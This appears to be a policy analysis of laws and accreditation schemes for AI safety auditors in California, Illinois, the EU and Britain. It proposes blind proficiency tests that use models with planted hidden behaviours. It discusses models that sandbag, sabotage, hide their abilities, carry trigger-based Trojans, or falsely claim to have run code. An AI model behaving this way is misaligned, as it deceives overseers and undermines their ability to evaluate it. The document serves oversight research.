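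An auditor who registers must list any certifications or accreditations and submit a standard operating procedure that cites the standards it applies. The procedure must also describe "the basis for any claims" the auditor makes about the accuracy, reliability or validity of its protocols, according to the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

This is the closest either California law comes to requiring evidence that an auditor's methods work, but it isn't very close. An auditor who advertises a detection rate of 80% would have to describe where the figure comes from, but one who makes no claim about accuracy apparently has nothing to describe. The rule might discourage invented figures, which would be useful, but it also gives a cautious auditor a reason not to publish any. The basis for a claim doesn't have to be a test with known answers either, and the auditor may redact trade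 secrets.

The original bill instead required a procedure detailed enough for an outsider to judge whether the auditor followed generally accepted best practice, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* (2025). This would have let outsiders check more closely whether the auditor followed accepted methods, but not whether those methods find anything.

The final law does set some sensible rules for auditors. The audit team must collectively have the expertise the audit needs. The report must describe the audit's limitations, including any important gaps in the auditor's access to information or systems. This may be the law's most useful requirement for readers deciding how much to trust a clean result. But the auditor gives the report to the company it audited, and the law does not require anyone to publish it.

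The final rules on employment are narrower than those in the 2025 bill, which would have stopped an auditor from taking a job with an audited company for 12 months after the audit. The law forbids an individual to seek, negotiate or accept a job there only while participating in the audit. This partly addresses Bak-Coleman's concern about pending job offers, but an auditor could still accept a job once the audit ended and start work the following week.

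The law deems licensed accountants to meet its standards on independence and staff expertise, and most of its reporting requirements, if they follow their profession's own rules, including those of the AICPA. The agency must pass its findings about accountants to the state's accountancy board, which then investigates. This avoids regulating the same firm twice, and the profession's rules do require competence. But the AICPA's trouble with boilerplate SOC 2 reports shows that such rules need enforcing, and experience with company accounts is weak evidence that someone can examine an AI system.

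### Would a registry breed distrust?

At a hearing on a draft of AB 1405, a representative of the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature" because the field has no objective standards for judging auditors. She said a registry without clear standards would lead to audits of questionable quality and "breed distrust", according to Citizen Portal. The Business Software Alliance, another trade association, opposed both bills, arguing that California would be creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing, as Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports. OpenAI, however, supported both bills.

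The head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported AB 1405, replied that businesses could not work without audited financial statements, and that registered auditors could bring similar confidence to AI. He called the bill "a good first step". The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, another supporter, described the bill's requirements as very basic and a starting point for stronger ones. Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic organisation, supported the two bills as complementary. SB 813 does supply part of what the Chamber said was missing by requiring the agency to identify standards for IVOs.

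The Chamber is right that registration is very weak evidence of quality, since good and weak auditors alike will have to register. But the bigger danger may be that people trust the registry too much. The law requires auditors to display their registration number on all advertising for covered audits, where it could easily look like a mark of approval. The agency must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement, but auditors do not have to say so in their advertisements.

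The comparison with financial statements also omits that regulators inspect the auditors of American listed companies, which may be part of why those audits are worth something. AB 1405 instead lets the agency investigate when someone reports a violation, and New York City received very few complaints under its law on hiring tools. A careless AI auditor's own staff are best placed to report it, and AB 1405 forbids the auditor to silence them or retaliate against them. The auditor's customers have much less reason to complain about an audit that was too easy to pass.

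Waiting for standards also has a drawback, because developers are already testing their own models without any outside standard. The registry would at least identify the auditors, require them to keep records for ten years, and give the state grounds to remove dishonest ones. These modest benefits would be available even before anyone knows how to measure detection.

### From voluntary to compulsory

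On 18 September, California Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) moved the agency's deadline for the IVO criteria from 1 January 2028 to 1 May 2027, and for the registry from 1 January 2029 to 1 December 2027. It did not change the date from which auditors must register, so registration may be voluntary for the registry's first 13 months.

The order also asked for recommendations on stronger laws. One idea was to place IVOs inside the offices of large developers to carry out periodic audits and evaluations. Another was to have independent parties verify the safety frameworks and risk assessments that developers must file. A third was a "kill switch" for advanced models, which an IVO would test continually.

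The agency's report came out on 18 November, after consultation with four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Rob Reich of Stanford. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends that the state set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. Its recommendations would also allow the state to order a dangerous model shut down immediately in an emergency, and to cap the use of AI to build more powerful versions of itself.

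These recommendations are not yet law, but they may be soon. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra pledged to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). In early December, Newsom was planning another order to help agencies put new AI rules into effect faster (Wolffe, *Newsom plans executive order to speed up AI safety laws*, 2026). On 7 December, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) described the Assure Act, a bill that would put outside auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models.

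Compulsory evaluation would make the IVO criteria much more important. The agency is writing them for a voluntary scheme, in which a developer that distrusts an IVO can hire another evaluator or none. If a later law allows only IVOs to carry out compulsory evaluations, the same criteria will determine who can examine the most dangerous models. Few organisations can do this work now, so strict criteria might leave too few evaluators, while loose criteria would admit poorly qualified ones.

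The faster timetable adds to this problem. The agency could review CVs and conflict policies by May 2027, but building a fair test with hidden problems would take longer, so the first criteria will probably rely on credentials. The law requires the agency to review its criteria regularly, so it could add such a test later, though evaluators that already have the designation would have little reason to support one.

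Making evaluations compulsory would not solve the conflict of interest either. *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026) lists conflicts of interest among the problems California is still trying to solve, along with the difficulty of auditing a technology that people can use for almost anything. A developer that must be evaluated but can choose its evaluator is in much the same position as the Gujarat factories that chose their own auditors.

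### Illinois and the federal draft

Illinois has gone further than California in requiring audits, but not in regulating auditors. Its legislature passed SB 315 in 2026, and by July the governor had signalled that he would sign it. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of SB 813, SB 315 requires developers of large models with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a framework for preventing catastrophes. They must also hire a third party every year to audit whether they comply with the law.

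The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work and must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The audit report must name the people involved, describe the method and the information reviewed, and disclose any conflicts of interest. The state's attorney general and emergency management officials can see the full report, while the public gets a summary. These requirements make it easier to judge how careful an audit was, but the committee does not mention any licence, test or record of finding problems in past audits that an auditor must have.

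An audit of this kind could also be done properly and still miss a dangerous model, because the auditor must check whether the developer complies with the law, including by following its own framework. If that framework relies on a weak test for deception and the developer runs the test faithfully, an honest auditor would report compliance. Annual compliance audits are therefore a good way to deal with developers that ignore their promises, but they do little when the promised measures are ineffective.

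A federal draft, the Great American AI Act, would deal with part of this weakness. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it for discussion in June 2026. It would require large developers to hire a licensed IVO twice a year to check compliance and also assess whether the developer's framework, risk monitoring and precautions were adequate. Developers would have to provide unredacted records and access to staff.

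The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, would license the IVOs and set their qualifications, conflict-of-interest rules and standards of practice. It could also suspend or revoke a licence. The Center would therefore largely determine whether any of this involved evidence of detection.

The Center would be unusually well placed to collect such evidence, because it would receive the results of the IVOs' work and also evaluate AI systems itself. If it examined some of the same models, it could use its own results as a backcheck to see which IVOs had missed problems. The committee's account of the draft does not mention a duty to make this comparison. The draft would require the Center to publish summaries of the combined findings, but these would cover the industry's models and would not show the public which evaluators were good at examining them.

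Other states are trying variations. In its letter on SB 813, TechNet mentions an IVO proposal in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut, and warns that developers could face conflicting definitions of best practice. This concern about paperwork is reasonable, but some variety could help us learn which evaluators are good, provided that at least one state measures what its evaluators catch.

### The European Union and Britain

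The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them for "systemic risks", such as helping someone build a biological weapon. Developers can sign a 2025 code of practice to show that they comply. Those that sign also agree to have "adequately qualified" independent evaluators test a model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a suitable evaluator after a proper search. A developer that can't find one must take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

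To be adequately qualified under the code, an evaluator must have significant expertise in the particular risk, as well as skill and experience in testing models. It must also have appropriate information security and agree to protect confidential information. These criteria are better than a general security certificate because they require knowledge of the specific risk being evaluated. But experience only shows that an evaluator has tested models before, and it did not clearly predict detection in Shenoy and colleagues' study.

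Under the code, the developer normally selects the evaluator. But the AI Act also allows the European Commission to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, in which case the developer does not choose the evaluator.

Britain's 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance, which includes evaluation and auditing, compared three options for government support: certifying individual professionals, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting the firms they work for. The government considered professional certification the most promising first step, largely because technical standards for AI assurance were too immature to support the other two. It planned to begin with a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills the work requires.

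The reasoning about standards is sound, because if nobody knows which procedure reliably finds deception in a model, certifying one could entrench a bad method. Accrediting firms against that procedure would repeat the mistake. But certifying people doesn't entirely avoid the problem, because someone still has to decide what a competent evaluator knows. An examination on ethics and regulations may select conscientious people who are no better at finding hidden behaviour. A practical examination with planted problems would be more informative, and it wouldn't require an agreed procedure because candidates could use any method.

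An evaluation's result also depends on the conditions people work under. AuditBench showed that the same searcher can do much better or worse with different tools. Similarly, a certified expert with poor access or too little time may do worse than a less experienced colleague with good access and plenty of time. A certificate for an individual would therefore have to describe the conditions under which that person had succeeded.

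| Measure | Who must undergo evaluation | Who may evaluate | What the evaluator must show | Evidence of past detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 (law) | Nobody | IVOs that the state designates, or others | Risk expertise, skilled staff, managed conflicts, independence | Not required, but the agency could ask |
| California AB 1405 (law) | Nobody | Registered auditors only, for covered audits from 2029 | Standards used, basis for any accuracy claims, independence | Only as support for the auditor's own claims |
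| California report, November 2026 (recommendations) | AI companies, at every stage | Independent testers | Depends on future legislation | Depends on future legislation |
| Illinois SB 315 (passed by legislature) | Large developers, yearly | Third-party auditors | Method, staff, conflicts of interest | None mentioned |
| Great American AI Act (federal draft) | Large developers, twice a year | Licensed IVOs | Qualifications set by a federal centre | Up to the centre |
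| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Signatories' riskiest models, with exceptions | Qualified independent evaluators | Expertise in the risk, testing experience, security | None |
| UK roadmap (policy) | Nobody | Anyone | Nothing yet; professional certification planned | None |

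## What would proposed accreditation schemes check?

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies have until 31 January to put minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls in place, so some auditors may start before those standards exist.

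Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the September accord behind these pledges doesn't define who is qualified to do the audits, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs Schellman, which sells assessments of this kind.

Private organisations have proposed or launched several schemes that could help fill this gap. Some would approve evaluators, while others grade individual audits or certify AI products. A useful test for each scheme is whether an evaluator that never finds a problem could keep its approval.

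A few clean reports shouldn't count against an evaluator, because the models may be safe. Suppose again that one model in ten has a dangerous behaviour, and ignore false alarms. An evaluator with an 80% detection rate would find nothing in ten evaluations about 43% of the time, and one with a 30% detection rate about 74% of the time. Over 50 evaluations, those chances would fall to 1.5% and 22%, but few AI evaluators will do 50 comparable evaluations soon. A good scheme therefore needs some way to check whether clean reports were right, rather than just counting them.

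### A clearinghouse that assigns the auditors

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would oversee AI auditing firms and accredit those that meet minimum benchmarks and standards. The clearinghouse would also assign auditors to developers, so that developers could not choose their own. Industry fees would fund the auditors, though companies could choose whether to take part.

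The Gujarat experiment gives some support to central assignment, but the law required those audits. Under an opt-in scheme, a developer that gets a harsh report could stop paying. Individual auditors would not have to please their clients, but the clearinghouse might still want them to be lenient, because its income would depend on developers staying.

The Federation argues for private auditors under government oversight partly because it worries that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and more open to partisan influence. However, a federal clearinghouse, which would decide who examines whom, could come under the same influence.

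The "minimum benchmarks" would determine whether an evaluator that finds nothing could stay accredited. They could require a minimum score on finding hidden problems in models, which a poor evaluator would fail, or a minimum number of qualified staff, which it might easily meet. The clearinghouse would be well placed to check results because it could assign a second firm to some of the same models. If it did this for a random fifth of audits, a firm that did ten audits a year would have an 89% chance of being rechecked at least once that year.

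Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes an industry fund that an independent nonprofit would run with advice from companies and civil society. To qualify, assessors would need strong internal security and "a demonstrated track record in red-teaming", which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

An evaluator that had never found anything would struggle to show such a record, which makes the fund's entry requirement unusually good. But a list of successes leaves out the misses. An evaluator that attacks many weak systems will also have a longer list than one that attacks a few strong ones, and a new evaluator will have no list.

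### Grading the audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes grading each audit by how much confidence readers should have in its conclusions, using four AI Assurance Levels from AAL-1 to AAL-4. At each higher level, the auditor takes less on trust and the audit covers more of the company.

The proposal recommends AAL-1, which represents the best of current practice, as the starting point for developers of advanced models. AAL-2 gives auditors more access to non-public information, relies less on the company's own statements, and covers risks across the whole company instead of a single system. The proposal calls for the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon. Audits at AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet possible, so it suggests research and early pilots. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

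These levels would help readers, who could otherwise mistake a short test for a deep investigation.

But the levels mostly describe access and scope, so they are a poor measure of the auditor's skill. Two evaluators could both do AAL-2 audits and have very different detection rates. AuditBench showed that more access to a model's internals doesn't reliably help a searcher. Even AAL-4 is about deception by the company, and an honest company can still have a model that hides its abilities even from its developer.

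Brundage and colleagues would also have audit findings expire automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true. For example, a finding might hold only while the model's safeguards stay unchanged. This is better than a fixed yearly renewal, because a developer can change a model within days of an audit.

The levels apply to audits, so Brundage and colleagues propose separate accreditation for auditors, with several tiers and endorsements for specialities. An evaluator might be approved to test for biological risks but not for deception. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" could revoke accreditation, and the government would have the final say on its standards.

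This body is modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, whose inspections were followed by fewer breaches in Liu's study. But the board's inspectors look at the quality of an auditor's evidence. In the 2025 inspections, they found far fewer cases than a year earlier in which an audit firm had too little evidence for its opinion, according to the Journal of Accountancy. An AI evaluator could do well on that measure by collecting a lot of evidence with tests that never reveal anything.

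Another of their recommendations is more likely to expose such an evaluator. AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers would fund independent analysis of the quality of audits and auditors, and the results would be public. The analysts could find out which problems each evaluator had missed by repeating some evaluations or following up on problems that emerged later. From the reports alone, they could probably judge only how well an evaluator writes.

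The proposal does not settle who should pay for the audits. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on making auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Until then, they would require auditors to disclose financial relationships and wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate or certify AI, including METR and Apollo Research, so they know more than most people about what the work requires but also have an interest in the market they describe.

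The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter on embedded evaluators instead sets conditions for the developer's relationship with its evaluators. An evaluator could meet all of these conditions and still find no problems. Using several evaluators, as the letter requests, could expose this, but only if someone records which evaluator found each problem.

### Accrediting the certifiers

ISO/IEC 42006 is the most established of these schemes but the furthest from testing for dangerous behaviour. It was released on 7 July 2025 and sets requirements for the bodies that certify organisations to ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI (ISO/IEC, 2025).

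*New standard for firms certifying AI management systems*, from the British accountancy body ICAEW, says the standard covers skills, independence, confidentiality and process. An audit needs people who understand AI, auditing, ethics, the law and the client's industry, and ICAEW says no single person is likely to have all these skills.

As is usual for ISO standards, an organisation pays a certifier, and a national accreditation body checks the certifier. BSI, a British standards body that also sells certification, says the new standard will let clients rely on auditors with "standardized competencies and sufficient rigour". National bodies in the United States, the Netherlands and Britain have accredited BSI for ISO/IEC 42001.

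ICAEW lists no requirement about how many real problems a certifier finds. A certifier with suitable staff and orderly files could apparently approve every client and stay accredited, unless the accreditation body became suspicious and investigated. Even a very strict certifier would mostly find faults in how a company manages AI, such as a missing risk assessment.

An evaluator like METR also couldn't use this route to prove its skill, because it tests models and does not certify management systems. ISO/IEC 17025, the laboratory standard, would be a better starting point because it includes comparisons of results.

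### SOC 2 with tests of the product

The AICPA is trying to combine an audit of a company's controls with tests of what its AI does. Bramwell (2026) reported in October that the AICPA had joined with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the joint certification is in a pilot and should launch fully in early 2027.

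In the SOC 2 half, an accountant examines the company's controls as before. The other half, AIUC-1, is a set of more than 50 requirements for AI agents. Zeltser explains in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that an auditor accredited by AIUC collects evidence and writes a report, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. Sensiba, an audit firm with provisional accreditation, says the auditor must review the agent's production code, configuration and logs. Schellman, the first accredited auditor, says the tests use thousands of hostile scenarios based on real incidents.

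AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter. On average, a buyer would find that the latest test was about six and a half weeks old, compared with six months if AIUC tested only once a year. Zeltser notes, however, that the certificate reflects only the yearly audit, so the buyer has to ask for the latest results.

These tests are a large improvement on SOC 2 alone, because testers attack the product instead of only reading about it. CFO Dive reports that KPMG put one of its AI tools through more than 900 tests, which found no critical or major vulnerabilities. If one test in 300 would have exposed a serious fault, 900 independent tests would have missed it only about 5% of the time. The result is good evidence about the kinds of attack AIUC tried, but very weak evidence about others.

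The tests are also uneven. Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy some of the requirements on safety and effects on society. A buyer who cares about dangerous behaviour would presumably most want real tests for those requirements.

Under AIUC-1, the company that sells an agent chooses the auditor and decides which agent to certify, and the standard doesn't define "AI agent". Buyers may therefore see a certificate for a product that differs slightly from the one they use.

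AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests and issues the certificates, and it also sells insurance for AI agents. Zeltser compares this arrangement with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies that wanted good ratings paid for them. AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict, because their insurance business loses money if a certified agent causes harm.

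The founders have a reasonable point. An insurer has more at stake than a certifier that only collects a fee, and claims will give it a record of some of the problems its tests missed, which few evaluators have. But the policy's maximum payout limits the insurer's incentive. If the maximum is $10 million, an accident that does $1 billion of damage costs the insurer no more than one that does $10 million. The insurer could also charge higher premiums to make up for a mediocre test instead of improving it.

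AIUC could discover that an accredited auditor never finds problems if its own tests or later claims contradicted the auditor's reports. AIUC would then decide whether to remove the auditor, since Zeltser describes no outside accreditation body above it. Failures by AIUC's own testers would be harder to detect, because someone outside the company would have to give them agents with known faults and count how many they found.

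| Scheme | What it approves | Who runs it | Who pays | Could an evaluator that never finds anything stay in? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse | Auditors | A federal clearinghouse | Companies that opt in, through fees | Depends on the minimum benchmarks |
| Industry fund in Tech Policy Press | Assessors | An independent nonprofit | AI companies, through the fund | It would struggle to get in without a record |
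| Accreditation in *Frontier AI Auditing* | Auditors, with a separate level for each audit | An accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors" | Open, with alternatives to payment by the developer encouraged | Depends on whether anyone checks its findings |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Certifiers of AI management systems | National accreditation bodies | Organisations that want a certificate pay the certifier | Apparently yes, if its processes are in order |
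| SOC 2 with AIUC-1 | Companies' controls and their AI agents | AICPA and AIUC | Companies that sell agents | For AIUC-1 auditors, AIUC decides |

### Is it too early to accredit evaluators?

Most people who sell AI assurance want accreditation soon. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* quotes several of them. Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, would build accreditation first because clients can't tell which evaluators can do the work. Large companies tend to call one of a few well-known evaluators. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another assurance firm, argues that paid evaluators will always look partial to their clients, so an accreditor has to oversee them and enforce the rules.

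Desai asks for much the same: minimum qualifications, open methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent review of quality. To show why such rules matter, Desai points out that a firm that assesses safety controls it helped a developer design is judging its own work.

These firms would benefit from the rules they propose, because they already have experience with accreditation and requiring it would bring them customers. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor's commentary, is open about this, arguing that a credible market also protects careful auditors from cheaper, careless ones. The argument is commercial, but protecting careful auditors would also benefit the public. If buyers can't recognise careful work, they have little reason to pay for it, and an auditor who spends three weeks on a job will lose customers to one who spends three days.

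The main difficulty is that nobody can describe competent work in enough detail to write a standard for it. Brown told Fathom that there are "no hard standards" for what counts as sufficient testing. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, said she has to help every client define a good result. Illinois has the same problem with its new audit requirement. The Chicago Tribune's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) criticizes the requirement for describing a profession that does not exist.

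An accreditor that starts now would have to approve methods that may turn out to be bad. Evaluators would then have a reason to keep using those methods, because switching to better ones could put their accreditation at risk. The British government had a similar concern when it decided that standards were too immature to use for accrediting firms. Brundage and colleagues support accreditation but also worry that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise" or fall behind changes in AI.

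Early accreditation could also push out small evaluators. If it cost $100,000 a year, it would take a tenth of a $1 million budget but only a thousandth of a $100 million one. A university group that tests models twice a year might stop testing, even if it is very good at finding problems.

Critical evaluators have another reason to worry, because AI companies would probably help write the rules. Brundage and colleagues want legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith, if they follow established best practices. This would help many evaluators, but if the best practices are narrow, researchers with unusual methods might not be protected. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns more generally that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. For instance, a developer could point to a clean report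 from an accredited evaluator after its model had caused harm.

Waiting wouldn't necessarily protect small evaluators either. Without accreditation, buyers choose by reputation, which favours the few evaluators they already know. Fathom fears that the largest incumbents will define the field by default. Official approval might at least help an unknown evaluator get a meeting with a buyer. The six companies in the White House accord are also hiring auditors now, whether or not there are rules.

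The two sides are partly arguing about different rules. Rules on independence can probably come first, as the assurance firms say. A developer shouldn't pick its own auditor or pay more for a clean report, and that is clear without knowing how to detect deception in a model. Mistakes in these rules would also be fairly easy to correct.

Setting requirements for methods early is much riskier. Chowdhury suggests telling evaluators what an evaluation should accomplish and letting them choose the tests, which seems right while methods are changing so fast. But an accreditor would still need to know whether the evaluators had accomplished what was asked.

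Competence is somewhere in between. The assurance firms are right that an evaluator needs expertise, but a rule based on years of experience or professional qualifications would favour firms like them. Shenoy and colleagues also found no clear link between experience and catching sabotage. If an accreditor must rely on credentials at first, it could make the approval temporary and limit it to particular kinds of test. It should also leave unaccredited evaluators free to examine models and publish what they find. Roche found the flaw in Infineon's chips while working outside the certification process.

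## How could evaluators be tested on what they catch?

Medical and forensic laboratories regularly take proficiency tests, in which an organiser sends them samples with known contents and marks their answers. AI evaluators could take similar tests on models in which the organiser has planted hidden behaviours. A second evaluator could also recheck some of their real work, and a public register could record evaluators' findings for comparison with later incidents.

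### Announced tests

American rules for clinical laboratories, such as the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 493.827 Standard; Mycology* (2011), set a pass mark of 80% for each round of testing. A laboratory's performance is unsuccessful if it fails two rounds in a row or two out of three. Judging several rounds together makes small tests more useful. With five samples per round, a laboratory that gets 90% of samples right will fail about 8% of rounds but will fail two in a row less than 1% of the time. A laboratory that gets half right will fail two in a row about 66% of the time.

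These tests can show who makes the mistakes. *CAP/ACMG proficiency testing for biochemical genetics laboratories* reports that a minority of laboratories made most of the errors in 11 years of American-run tests for inherited disorders of metabolism. Laboratories also did worse on cases with subtle signs.

It is less clear that proficiency tests make laboratories better. Westgard, a website about laboratory quality, quotes a review that found no study proving that taking part in them reduces errors on patients' samples. There is therefore a stronger case for using tests to pick good AI evaluators than for using them to improve evaluators.

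### What blind tests revealed

Most laboratories know when they are being tested. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* mentions anecdotal reports of laboratories stopping other work to focus on the test samples. A blind test avoids this by disguising the samples as ordinary work.

The US Environmental Protection Agency's *National Lead Laboratory Accreditation Program* (2001) describes a comparison of announced and blind testing. A group of recognised laboratories had all passed an announced test on lead in dust and paint. Twelve of their customers then included samples from the same batches in their normal deliveries, without telling the laboratories. About 11% of the blind results fell outside the limits that every laboratory had met in the announced test.

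Each laboratory analysed only one announced sample of each type, so luck could explain some of the difference. But if each of the 31 announced results had also had an 11% chance of failing, all 31 would have passed only about 2% of the time. The failures came from a few laboratories, which makes luck somewhat more plausible than this figure suggests. The laboratories had the same official recognition throughout, much as Gujarat's auditors had the same certificates under both payment systems.

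Laboratories can do better on announced tests than in routine work because the test specimens are easier to identify, as well as because staff take extra care. *Evaluation of mycology laboratory proficiency testing* (Reilly et al., 1999) compared how accurately laboratories identified fungi in announced tests in New York State and in samples from patients. Error rates were similar for one common yeast but significantly higher on patients' samples for several other fungi. The researchers thought this was partly because the organisers had sent specimens grown in ideal conditions. An AI evaluator could similarly do well on planted behaviours that are more clear-cut than real ones.

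The Houston Forensic Science Center, which does most of its work for the city's police, has gone further than almost any other crime laboratory in testing its analysts. It is accredited under ISO/IEC 17025, which requires only tests that analysts know about (Houston Forensic Science Center, 2016). Since 2015 its quality staff have also tested analysts without their knowledge by inventing cases and sending them in through the police property room. By 2018 they aimed to make these fake cases about 5% of the workload.

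*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that analysts completed 901 fake cases in the programme's first three years or so, all with satisfactory results. Blind testing therefore doesn't always expose poor work. But because the fake cases went through the whole system, they did expose faults that an announced test would probably have missed. In one case, both a supervisor and an analyst overlooked a ticked box asking for a fingerprint examination.

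Disguising the fake cases took some effort. Analysts recognised 51 of them, for instance because the handwriting on a form was too neat for a police officer. One examiner guessed correctly because a gun "smelled familiar", although she had never handled it. The laboratory gives analysts a Starbucks gift card for spotting a fake and fines them $1 for a wrong guess. It uses their reasons for suspecting a case to make later fakes more convincing.

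"Satisfactory" was also a generous standard. In Neuman, Hundl and colleagues' *Blind testing in firearms* (2022), Houston's examiners compared bullets and cartridge cases from 51 fake cases. They never wrongly matched two items or wrongly ruled out a match, but they called 40% of comparisons inconclusive, including 74% of those where the items came from different guns. The laboratory accepts such answers when the marks are too poor to support a conclusion, and it had made some comparisons hard on purpose. Under the same rule, an AI evaluator could answer "inconclusive" for three quarters of dangerous models and have no errors counted against it.

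Test organisers can also have a reason to be lenient. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) reports that the provider of the main commercial proficiency test for firearms examiners has admitted to commercial pressure to make its tests easier, and that examiners usually make errors on 1% or less of the answers. In 2023 the provider issued a harder test in which none of the bullets matched the sample. Examiners declared a false match 19% of the time, not counting one easy comparison. Some said they had assumed that at least one bullet had to match.

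### Building the models

AI researchers have already tried the main parts of a planted test, including in the experiments on hidden goals and sandbagging described earlier. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's own audit process. A person working with an automated agent found all three planted saboteurs and did not flag two harmless models. However, the saboteurs had not been trained to hide, and three catches out of three are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 29%.

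None of these pilots appears to be a regular, secret test that competing evaluators can take. The design below is therefore new, although most of its parts come from the pilots and the laboratories.

The organiser should neither sell evaluations nor develop AI models. Its income should not depend on how many evaluators pass or come back, or it will face the same pressure as the firearms test provider. It would hire several teams to train models with hidden behaviours and assign each team a base model and a kind of behaviour, because the teams may otherwise make similar choices. *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*, a post about UK AISI's sandbagging experiment, reports that both halves of the model-building team started from Llama 3.3 70B, which made the sandbagging models less varied.

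The teams should also vary how they plant the behaviours. If every model in the test had the same kind of training, an evaluator might learn to recognise the training instead of the dangerous behaviour. TrojAI was a large American programme for detecting "Trojans", hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) notes that how a Trojan was inserted significantly affected how well one detection method worked.

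Before using a model in a test, the organiser has to confirm that it shows the planted behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that only seven of 13 AuditBench models built on a small open model showed their planted behaviour clearly enough to use. If the other six had been in an exam, evaluators could have lost marks for missing behaviour that was barely present. Houston had a similar problem when its quality staff contaminated a cocaine sample with methamphetamine, which made the answer key wrong. The analyst correctly reported both drugs.

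A planted behaviour may also be easier to find than a natural one. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some of their models readily confessed, so they added training to resist questioning. Other planted behaviours may be too artificial. *Lessons from building a model organism testbed* describes its own collection of deceptive models as too toy-like for the results to carry over to powerful AI.

The organiser could partly solve this by including behaviours that nobody planted. Kane and colleagues used one in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that sometimes claims to have run code when it cannot run any. Their ordinary test prompts did not trigger it, and an earlier team had needed a large automated search to find prompts that did. Evaluators will soon know about any published example, so developers would be a better source. They could lend models that misbehaved in internal tests, such as GPT-6.1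 Astra, which OpenAI shelved in September 2026.

Even an unrealistically easy test can help rule out evaluators. An evaluator that misses most of the obvious behaviours is unlikely to find subtle ones, but one that catches them all may still struggle with a real model.

### Keeping the answers secret

AuditBench's models are public, so they are good for practice but unsuitable for an exam. The organiser should use new models in each round, let evaluators examine them only on its own computers, and publish them afterwards for practice.

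Even a list of possible behaviours could tell evaluators too much. Kane and colleagues developed a method that trains a small part of a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour. A model that already has the behaviour tends to pick it up faster than one that doesn't. The method can work when the evaluator doesn't know what triggers the behaviour, but the evaluator has to guess which behaviour to try. An evaluator with a list of 20 possibilities could try them all.

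Evaluators will still train for the test. This is a problem only if they learn what the organiser tends to plant rather than how to find dangerous behaviour in general. To check, the organiser could draw a third of the behaviours in each round from kinds it has never used before, and report the scores on those separately. An evaluator that catches 90% of the familiar kinds but 40% of the new ones has probably trained too narrowly.

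### Adding clean models

The test also needs clean models, to count false alarms. Tests of laboratories have included clean samples for decades. Davis, Hawks and Blanke (1988), in *Assessment of laboratory quality in urine drug testing*, sent 50 laboratories samples with and without drugs. In Houston, 89 of the 317 blind cases in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis* were negative.

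The clean models need as much extra training as the others, on harmless material, so that evaluators can't tell them apart just by looking for signs of training. Kane and colleagues similarly trained a matching control for each of their models with a hidden behaviour. Evaluators also shouldn't know how many models are clean, or they may start guessing to reach the expected total, like the firearms examiners who expected a match.

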